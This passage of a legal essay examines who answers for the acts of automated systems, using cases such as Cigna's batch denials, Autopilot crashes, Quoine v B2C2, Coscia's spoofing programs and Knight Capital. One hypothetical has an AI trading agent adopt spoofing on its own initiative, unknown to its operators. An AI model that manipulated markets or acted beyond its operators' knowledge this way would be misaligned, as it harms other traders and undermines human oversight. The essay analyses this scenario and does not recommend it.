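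Failing the test matters less in Britain than it used to, because the 2025 Act generally allows solely automated decisions unless they rely on sensitive information such as health data. If such a decision is significant, the organization must tell the people affected and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A company might sensibly prefer to admit that its software decides and offer a real review to anyone who asks, rather than pay someone to approve every case with barely a look.

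None of these rules lets the organization disown the decision. If a bank refuses a loan, the refusal is the bank's whether a clerk considered the application carefully, glanced at it or never saw it. Article 22 is about whether a human made the decision, which doesn't affect its attribution to the bank.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for them. When the two didn't match, the system prepared a denial, and Cigna's doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, the shortest review alleged in any of these disputes.

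Cigna disputed this account. It said PxDx was simple sorting software for routine, inexpensive services, patients had already received the care, and the system helped it pay doctors faster. An average over batches also doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim. If a doctor decides once that a certain test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, applying that decision to a thousand identical claims might be no worse than a president listing marshals in one memorandum. But patients with the same diagnosis code may need the test for different reasons, and those reasons are in medical records that the doctors reportedly didn't open.

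Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They rely on the wording of their insurance plans, which left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead, finding it plausible that a denial produced by PxDx and signed in bulk wasn't the kind of decision the plans had promised. The judge considered only the patients' allegations, so the ruling didn't establish how long any doctor spent on a claim or whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate.

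Everyone in the case accepts that Cigna denied the claims. The dispute, as with Gulko's complaint, is over an assurance that a qualified person would use their judgment. The bakery owner gives no such assurance when she approves an order for flour, so the supplier has no reason to care how long she looked. Her review would matter to a customer if she signed a certificate stating that she had inspected a batch of bread for allergens, when her AI agent had filled it in and she had clicked "approve".

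## Rulings on drivers and pilots who monitor an automatic system

Ralph Gulko had Bock's complaint on his screen before it went to court, but a driver using cruise control only monitors the car and doesn't approve each change of speed in advance. By 1969 an American court had to decide whether the resulting speed was the driver's own act.

### Speeding on cruise control

Milton Packin said he had his cruise control repaired early one morning and then set it at 50 miles per hour, the speed limit. He didn't look at the speedometer again. The car "took off", and police radar clocked it at 69. Packin argued that the device, not he, had been driving, and that setting it at 50 proved he meant to obey the law.

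The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court rejected both arguments in *State v. Packin* (1969). It held that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still "driving" it, and can't escape a legal duty by delegating the task to a machine. The driver's intent didn't matter because speeding didn't require intent.

This is the tool view applied to a car, but the court also pointed out that Packin "had but to touch the brake" to slow down. That distinguished him from the driver in *State v. Kremer*, a 1962 Minnesota case, who went through a flashing red light because his brakes failed without warning. Kremer hadn't been negligent and had no chance to correct the failure, so he wasn't guilty.

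Keith Baker's case was harder because he said he had tried to step in. Kansas police caught him driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had pressed the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes without immediate success. The trial judge excluded all of it. Baker conceded that the state didn't have to prove intent, but argued that it still had to prove a voluntary act.

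In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas accepted that a driver has a defence if the speeding resulted from something unforeseen that he neither caused nor could prevent, but decided that a stuck cruise control doesn't qualify. It reasoned that brakes and throttles are essential parts of a car, whereas Baker had chosen to hand some of his control to an optional device. The court also noted that he managed to stop when the police told him to. His evidence might have justified a lighter penalty, but the fine was only $10.

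The distinction between essential and optional parts is not very convincing, because once the car is accelerating, a driver with a stuck throttle is in much the same position as one with a stuck cruise control. Courts in other states also disagreed on whether the failure of an essential part excuses a driver. A Connecticut court had accepted a broken throttle spring as a defence to speeding, while the Ohio Supreme Court refused to excuse a city bus driver whose brakes had failed, even though maintaining them wasn't his job.

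A better defence of the *Baker* ruling is that the driver could have kept his own foot on the pedal. Someone who uses a device for convenience, when they could easily have done the job themselves, has a weak claim to make other road users bear the risk. The bakery owner is in a similar position if she lets an AI agent place orders that she could place herself.

In *Brouse v. United States*, a 1949 case about a mid-air collision, a federal court in Ohio held that the people in charge of a plane on autopilot still had to keep a lookout. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, with no exception for when the autopilot is flying it.

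### The backup driver in Tempe

The duty to keep watch has also led to homicide charges. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the paid backup driver. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake.

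The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
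| 1.2 | The system predicted a collision and held back from braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the backup driver during that second. It had also switched off Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, too close for anyone to react.

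The NTSB nevertheless found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB determines causes but doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

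Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to review the case. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when, because the video of the collision probably wasn't accurate. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the video.

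A grand jury later indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor saying Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone. They also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee.

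Because of the plea, no court had to decide whether Vasquez was driving. The charges didn't really depend on that question, because negligent homicide and endangerment punish a person's own carelessness or recklessness. The state could rely on her failure to watch without treating the car's movements as hers. That reasoning doesn't fully answer the complaint that she was a moral crumple zone, since nobody at Uber faced charges over the one-second delay.

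### Manslaughter on Autopilot

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was at the wheel of a Tesla on Autopilot when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot can steer within a lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, but it is a Level 2 system on the automation scale of SAE, an engineering body, which means the driver must supervise it constantly.

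Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Aziz Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He could have been sentenced to more than seven years in prison but got two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. Fortune (2023) reported that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

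Here the charge did depend on who was driving, because California's offence of vehicular manslaughter applies to a person driving a vehicle. On *Packin*'s reasoning, the defendant was still driving while Autopilot was on. His use of Autopilot could still have affected whether his negligence was gross, but no jury considered that because of his plea.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor interviewed in Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023), agreed both that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle and that there was no evidence that the driver, Aziz Riad, meant to kill anyone. He added that Tesla's engineers arguably should know that people will trust systems like Autopilot too much. The victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla.

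### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case was the first in which a federal jury considered Tesla's share of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

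The federal trial court in Miami set out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot was steering, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator and had raised the speed to 62 mph, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't brake or sound a warning. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert, which was of little use because McGee was looking at the floor.

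In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot after a driver ignores repeated alerts. He often restored it by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. He had one strikeout earlier on the trip that ended in the crash. He accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for responding to stop signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the collision. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

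Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, because an injury can have several legal causes and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on a two-lane rural road. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Bloom admitted that no design could guarantee that McGee would have left his phone alone, but the plaintiffs didn't need such a guarantee to get to trial.

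In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share. The compensation is 33% of losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant at the trial.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the technologies the plaintiffs wanted weren't standard in the industry.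 They add that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane can stop for threats that aren't there and be hit from behind.

The plaintiffs partly answered this with expert testimony that Cadillac's Super Cruise already prevented drivers from using it on unsuitable roads. This suggests that Tesla could have imposed the restriction, although one competitor's system doesn't establish an industry custom. The appeals court could also uphold Tesla's liability but reduce the punitive damages, which are almost five times the compensation.

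### A share of the fault is not a share of the driving

The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility for the harm and Tesla the rest. McGee was the driver throughout, and the plaintiffs' own expert accepted that drivers remain responsible for driving safely when features like Autopilot are on. Tesla was at fault for its own conduct in designing and selling a car that let inattentive people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

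Attribution usually has a yes-or-no answer. A judge in Packin's case could hardly have attributed part of the speeding offense to the cruise control's manufacturer. Fault, however, can be divided, because several people can contribute to the same harm through different acts, and the division affects how much each owes.

The same percentages can also produce different results depending on who sues. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that if McGee had been the one injured, his 67% share of the fault would have prevented him from recovering anything in most states. His role as the driver and the defect in Tesla's design would have been the same.

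If a confusing screen hid the quantity in the 400-sack order, a court might hold the AI agent's developer partly responsible for the bakery's loss, but that wouldn't make the developer a party to the contract with the supplier.

Dividing fault may first require establishing what the person was controlling. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A driver who does that is controlling the car's speed rather than only monitoring it.

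### Laws that let the driver look away

In *Packin* and *Baker*, the courts assumed that the driver should be watching. Germany and Britain have passed laws for cars whose users may stop watching for a time, and the two countries treat those users differently.

Since 2017, section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, has treated anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car as a driver, even while they aren't steering personally. The driver may turn away from the road but must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving. According to an official report published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge in each case.

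A German driver who is legally reading email when the car hits someone is still the driver, but may have done nothing wrong. The driver's liability to compensate the victim depends on fault, but the victim can usually claim from the car's keeper, normally its owner, who is strictly liable. A 2026 research paper for the Bundestag sets out both kinds of liability.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further by creating a "user-in-charge", a person in an authorised vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while an automated feature designed for such use is engaged. Under section 47, the user-in-charge doesn't commit an offence arising from how the vehicle is driven. There are exceptions, notably when the user fails to take back control within the time allowed after the car signals them to. The user can keep this protection even if the authorities have suspended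 or withdrawn the vehicle's authorisation.

The law firm SHMA explains that responsibility for how the car drives moves to an "authorised self-driving entity". This may be the manufacturer. A vehicle that can travel with no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. Another firm, Shoosmiths, notes that a 2018 statute had already confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles.

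British drivers probably can't rely on this protection yet. Section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, didn't take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and according to the official online text, some of the Act's provisions still aren't in force. The government has been aiming to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Even then, the protection will cover only authorised vehicles, so it wouldn't help someone using a system like McGee's, which requires constant supervision.

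If a car driving itself breaks the speed limit while its user is lawfully reading email, the user would probably avoid a penalty in both Germany and Britain. German law would treat the user as a driver who wasn't at fault, while British law wouldn't hold the user responsible for the driving.

### Whether the power to step in is enough

Packin lost partly because he could have touched the brake. This suggests a rule that whatever a machine does is your act if you can stop it and don't. But the warning may come too late, as it did for Vasquez, who had a fifth of a second to react.

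But neither Vasquez nor McGee was supposed to wait for an alert. McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 mph. When the law requires someone to watch continuously, the time to react begins when an attentive person would have noticed the danger. It begins with the alert only if the person was entitled to look away and the danger wasn't already obvious. The objection is therefore much stronger for a German driver reading email than for McGee.

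Critics can reply that people who monitor automatic systems are rarely attentive. The NTSB described Vasquez's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and experiments on vigilance support the general point. This is a good reason to blame the person less and the designer more, but it's less useful for deciding who was driving. Under *Packin*, a bored driver would be just as guilty of speeding as an alert one.

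A more basic problem with the rule is that the power to intervene doesn't reliably identify whose act it was. Being able to pull the handbrake doesn't make a passenger the driver. The Kansas court in *Baker* discussed a New York case in which a passenger wasn't guilty when the car he was riding in entered private property. Britain's user-in-charge can by definition take control, yet the Act shields that person from driving offences. Baker, on the other hand, said he had tried three ways of switching off the cruise control, and the court still held that the speeding was his.

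Packin and Baker had both switched on the device while they had a legal duty to drive within the speed limit, and this counted against them. Their power to step in helped to show that they could have performed the duty, and it weakened their excuses.

The same distinction matters for the bakery owner watching orders on her second screen. If each order appears only after the agent has sent it, she can't stop it, but under the statutes on electronic contracts it's generally still legally hers because she put the agent to work. If the agent held each order for ten minutes so she could cancel it, the order would be no more hers than before, but she would find it much harder to blame the developer for an order she had ignored.

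## Enforcement and court cases on trading algorithms

George McGee had about 11 seconds to notice the stop sign, but a trading program can place, fill and cancel a series of orders in less than one second, so nobody can approve its trades one by one or stop a bad one by watching. The user supervises it mainly through standing instructions, fixed when somebody wrote the program and set its limits. Courts have readily treated the resulting trades as the user's, but they have found it harder to say what the user knew or intended at the moment of a trade, when no human was thinking about it.

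### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, arose from trading on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, and its program kept offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. The dispute began on 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

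B2C2, a company that traded on the exchange, used software that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders already there. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of the software, realized that it would stop working if it found no usable orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the thin market triggered another of Quoine's programs. It calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms made filled orders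 irreversible.

Neither the two customers nor anyone at B2C2 knew that these trades would take place. The court held that B2C2 and the customers had still made contracts when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. It drew on an English case in which insurers were bound by policies that their software had issued without their knowledge.

One of the judges, Lord Mance, raised a doubt about attribution that nobody had argued. Most of the bitcoin that Quoine's program sold for the customers wasn't in their accounts, and he wondered whether Quoine had authority to commit them to selling it. It was fair to frame this as a question of agency, because Quoine, a company that can legally be an agent, was running the program for the customers.

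### Knowledge in the programmer's mind

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only should have known, provided it behaved unconscionably. Both rules require a court to decide what B2C2 knew or should have known, but B2C2's software had been trading by itself.

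The trial judge considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program. Four of the five appeal judges agreed but extended the period to the moment of the trade and included the knowledge of anyone running the program. Without these changes, a trader could discover that his program was profiting from someone's error, leave it running, and argue that he hadn't known about the error when he wrote the program.

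The majority then asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. It found neither. Boonen had started with a very high figure and cut it to 50 and then to 10. He set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a sale at that price unlikely. To know that only a mistaken trader would accept it, he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's lapse and ended with the forced purchases.

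The majority also thought there was no mistake about the terms of the contracts, because both programs had worked as designed and had produced the contract price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down, but a mistake about the surrounding circumstances doesn't make a contract void.

Lord Mance dissented. When two people trade face to face, a court considers what each could see of the market at the time. He thought a court should do the same when the parties use computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had answered that question himself at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority took the same email as a sign of innocence, because a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown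 would have been unlikely to report it.

The majority's best argument is that the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave neither of them a final chance to reject a trade. If a court supplies one afterwards, nobody can rely on a completed trade. Lord Mance partly answered this by limiting relief to cases in which no third party had acquired an interest. But B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these resales should prevent the cancellation, but they show how quickly his remedy could become unavailable.

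Lord Mance seems right about the fairness of this particular result. The law of mistake exists to stop people from keeping windfalls they can see are errors, and B2C2 saw this error as soon as a human looked at it. The majority's approach puts a trader whose program runs unattended in a better position than one who sits at the screen. UNCITRAL's later rule on unexpected actions may raise the same problem, because it too depends on what the other party knew or should have known.

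The majority ruled for B2C2, but B2C2 did not get the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply since the trades. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand it over, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages that a court still had to assess.

### Intent shown by the design of a program

An algorithm has no mind, which is a bigger problem in criminal law because a prosecutor usually has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Since 2010, spoofing has been a crime in United States futures markets. It means placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Large spoof orders make other traders think that demand or supply has changed, and the price moves.

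Michael Coscia paid a programmer to build two programs that did this for him in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one round of trading in copper:

1. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price.
2. It placed much larger orders to buy, at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up until somebody bought his five contracts.
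3. It then offered to buy five contracts at a lower price and placed orders to sell 184. The apparent supply pushed the price back down.
4. It bought the five contracts cheaply and cancelled the large orders.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning him $1.4 million.

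Coscia can't have had a separate thought about each of those orders, but the statute required that he intend to cancel each one when it was placed. The court found enough evidence of that intent in how the programs worked. They cancelled a large order after a certain time, usually measured in milliseconds. They also cancelled it if someone began to fill it, or once the small order on the other side had gone through. Jeremiah Park, the programmer, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The trading records fitted this description. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones.

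Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. Many lawful orders also have cancellation built in. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is canceled unless all of it can be filled immediately. The court answered that a trader who places a fill-or-kill order hopes it will be filled, whereas Coscia meant to cancel his large orders whatever happened. A single cancellation rule might not reveal that difference in purpose, but Coscia's three rules together did, because they made it almost certain that a large order would be canceled.

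Before the trial, a regulator's lawyers asked Coscia why his program treated large and small orders differently. "That's just how it was programmed," he replied. The jury convicted him, and he received a three-year prison sentence. If anything, the program made the case against him easier to prove, because he had decided in advance when it would cancel orders. A trader who cancels orders by hand can say he changed his mind each time.

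### The programmer who placed no orders

Park testified for the prosecution and was never charged, but prosecutors did charge Jitesh Thakkar, who ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small software company in Chicago. Thakkar's customer was Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who later pleaded guilty to spoofing and whose trading allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes.

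Sarao approached Thakkar in 2011, after the crash, with a specification for a new tool. The exchange filled orders at the same price on a first come, first served basis, so an order at the back of the queue was the least likely to be filled. According to the criminal complaint, the DOJ's *United States of America v. Jitesh Thakkar* (2018), the tool kept Sarao's order there by changing its size. If he had an order for 300 contracts and someone joined the queue behind him with more than ten, the tool changed his order to 299, then back to 300 when the next such order arrived. Each increase sent his order to the back. A draft contract that Thakkar allegedly emailed to Sarao noted that "he doesn't want to be hit" on these orders, meaning that he didn't want them filled.

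This looks like the kind of design that led to Coscia's conviction, but the prosecution of Thakkar failed. Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) reports that Sarao, the government's main witness, was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to see what the tool was for. Sarao also conceded that he alone had decided when to place and cancel orders and whether to use the back-of-the-queue function, and that he and Thakkar had never agreed to spoof the market. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial. The jury then split 10 to 2 in his favour on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

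Thakkar's lawyers compared him to a salesman whose customer uses a new phone to arrange a drug deal. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, by two lawyers at Thompson Hine, calls the comparison perhaps overly simplistic. It is, because phones aren't built to one buyer's specification. But the defence also argued that the tool had lawful uses, such as placing custom "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that didn't offer them. The judge had refused to tell the jurors that they could convict if Thakkar had deliberately avoided learning the truth, so they had to decide what he actually knew.

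The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the civil regulator of the futures markets, had more success against the company. In 2020 Edge accepted a court order finding that it had programmed the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof with it. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) reports that Edge had to pay $72,600, three times what it had earned from the work, and was banned from programming for the futures markets for two years. The CFTC dropped its claims against Thakkar himself. Because the order was a settlement, no judge or jury tested the finding about what Edge knew.

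None of these proceedings treated the trades as Thakkar's own. The orders were Sarao's because he decided when to use the tool, and Thakkar could be guilty only of helping him. This makes the *Quoine* ruling harder to apply outside its facts. Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the company that traded, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as B2C2's. When a trader buys a program from an outside firm, the person who understands its design is not the one who profits from the trades. The Singapore judges partly allowed for this by also counting the knowledge of whoever runs the program, but they didn't explain why a programmer's thoughts while writing code should count as the knowledge of a customer he has never met.

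### A duty to keep control

Regulators can avoid questions about anyone's state of mind by requiring a particular firm to keep control. In the United States, only brokers and similar firms can send orders directly to a stock exchange, and some let customers' programs trade through their connection. In response, the stock market regulator's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2010) requires a firm with access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would break rules that apply before a trade. The firm must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Its staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, according to the SEC staff's guidance on the rule.

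The first firm the SEC penalized under this rule was Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. Its disaster on 1 August 2012 took several separate failures:

1. Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program and had to update its order router. The router took each large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent.
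2. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's servers. Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, notes that no other technician checked.
3. The old code on that server depended on a feature that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight had moved this feature at some earlier point and never retested the code.
4. When the market opened, orders for the new program activated the old code. As UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains, the router then couldn't recognize when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

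Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News reports that Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders in response and traded 397 million shares, and that the company lost more than $460 million.

People were present at Knight Capital throughout, but their supervision made little difference. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the 45-minute problem, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

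The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight for inadequate safeguards, including the lack of controls that would have stopped the router, and for inadequate reviews of those safeguards. Knight also bore a trading loss about 38 times as large because the trades were its own, even though nobody at the firm had wanted them and the router had plainly malfunctioned. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, includes among its lessons that firms need controls that halt a system when it starts to behave abnormally, and such controls don't depend on someone reading an email.

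The European Union has imposed similar duties since 2018 under MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, and the accompanying technical standards. They apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm, including those that trade only for themselves. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market before using them. It must employ enough people who understand them, and its compliance staff need at least a general grasp of how they work. It must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. A firm that buys software from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting these duties.

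The European standards also require real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. That is fast for a person, but at the average rate on the morning of its collapse, Knight's router would have sent more than 7,000 orders in that time. An alert and a kill function can reduce the damage, but preventing it requires automatic limits.

Firms still hand over control that they are supposed to keep. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, lists recent failings by firms. Some relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. Others let an exchange set the financial limits on their orders without taking part in the decision. Limits set by the exchange might well stop a runaway program, but this arrangement breaches the rule because the firm is supposed to decide for itself how much risk its program may take.

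### Programs that choose their own strategy

The majority in *Quoine* confined its reasoning to programs like Boonen's, which always gave the same answer to the same inputs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The approaches that courts and regulators have used so far are all hard to apply to an AI agent that chooses its own trading strategy.

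Suppose a small fund tells an AI agent to make money on a futures market within certain risk limits. The agent discovers that it can move prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, as Coscia's programs did. A prosecutor would have no cancellation rule or conversation about decoys to use as evidence, and perhaps nobody at the fund knows what the agent is doing. The trades would still be the fund's, and it would have to honour them. But spoofing is a crime only if a person intended to cancel the orders, and perhaps nobody did. Ayres and Balkin propose presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. That presumption would help in a civil case, but it would be much harder to justify as a basis for sending the fund's manager to prison.

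If the manager notices the pattern and leaves the agent running because the pattern is profitable, a prosecutor could argue that she has adopted it as her plan, and the agent's later orders would look much more like Coscia's. The majority's rule in *Quoine* has a similar effect in contract law because it takes into account whatever the person running a program learns before the trade.

This unfortunately gives users a reason not to monitor their agents. A trader who monitors her agent may learn something that undoes her profitable contracts or helps to convict her, while one who doesn't may never learn it. The Singapore court treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. That covers a trader who suspects something and avoids checking, but not one who trusts the agent and has no suspicions. A regulated firm can't exploit this gap as easily, because American and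 European rules require it to monitor its agents.

The duty to control therefore carries over best to a system that learns. A limit on order size works whether or not anyone can explain the agent's strategy, and Knight would have been just as much at fault if its router had sent 4 million orders because of a strategy it had learned. Testing carries over less well, because an agent that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in the test. Limits on size and price catch only some kinds of misconduct. They would have stopped Knight's router early, but Coscia's scheme depended on cancelling orders, and each order might have looked acceptable by itself. To catch an agent that spoofs, a firm would have to look for patterns across thousands of orders, probably with another program.

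These duties also apply only to firms in a regulated market. No regulator requires the bakery owner to test her purchasing agent or install a kill switch. If the agent orders 400 sacks of flour from a supplier whose own program accepts automatically, the *Quoine* majority would consider what the person who wrote or ran the supplier's program knew. That person has probably never thought about her bakery, so she would probably have to pay for the flour.

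## Rulings on software that acts in a user's name online

Quoine's customers and B2C2 had all joined an exchange where programs traded with each other, but an online shop may not want to deal with its customers' programs. Amazon tried to keep out a shopping agent by suing its developer, Perplexity, for entering Amazon's computers without authorization. In August 2026 a federal appeals court concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't entered them, because the customers had.

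### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. It has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a cake tin on Amazon. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the process works roughly like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
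3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which may then request another page from Amazon.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity's machines made "no direct requests" to Amazon.com, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The article also reports that the Assistant can't log in to an account by itself and needs the user's manual authorization to buy anything. If so, the user supervises the purchase by approving it, but Perplexity's servers choose most of the clicks leading up to it.

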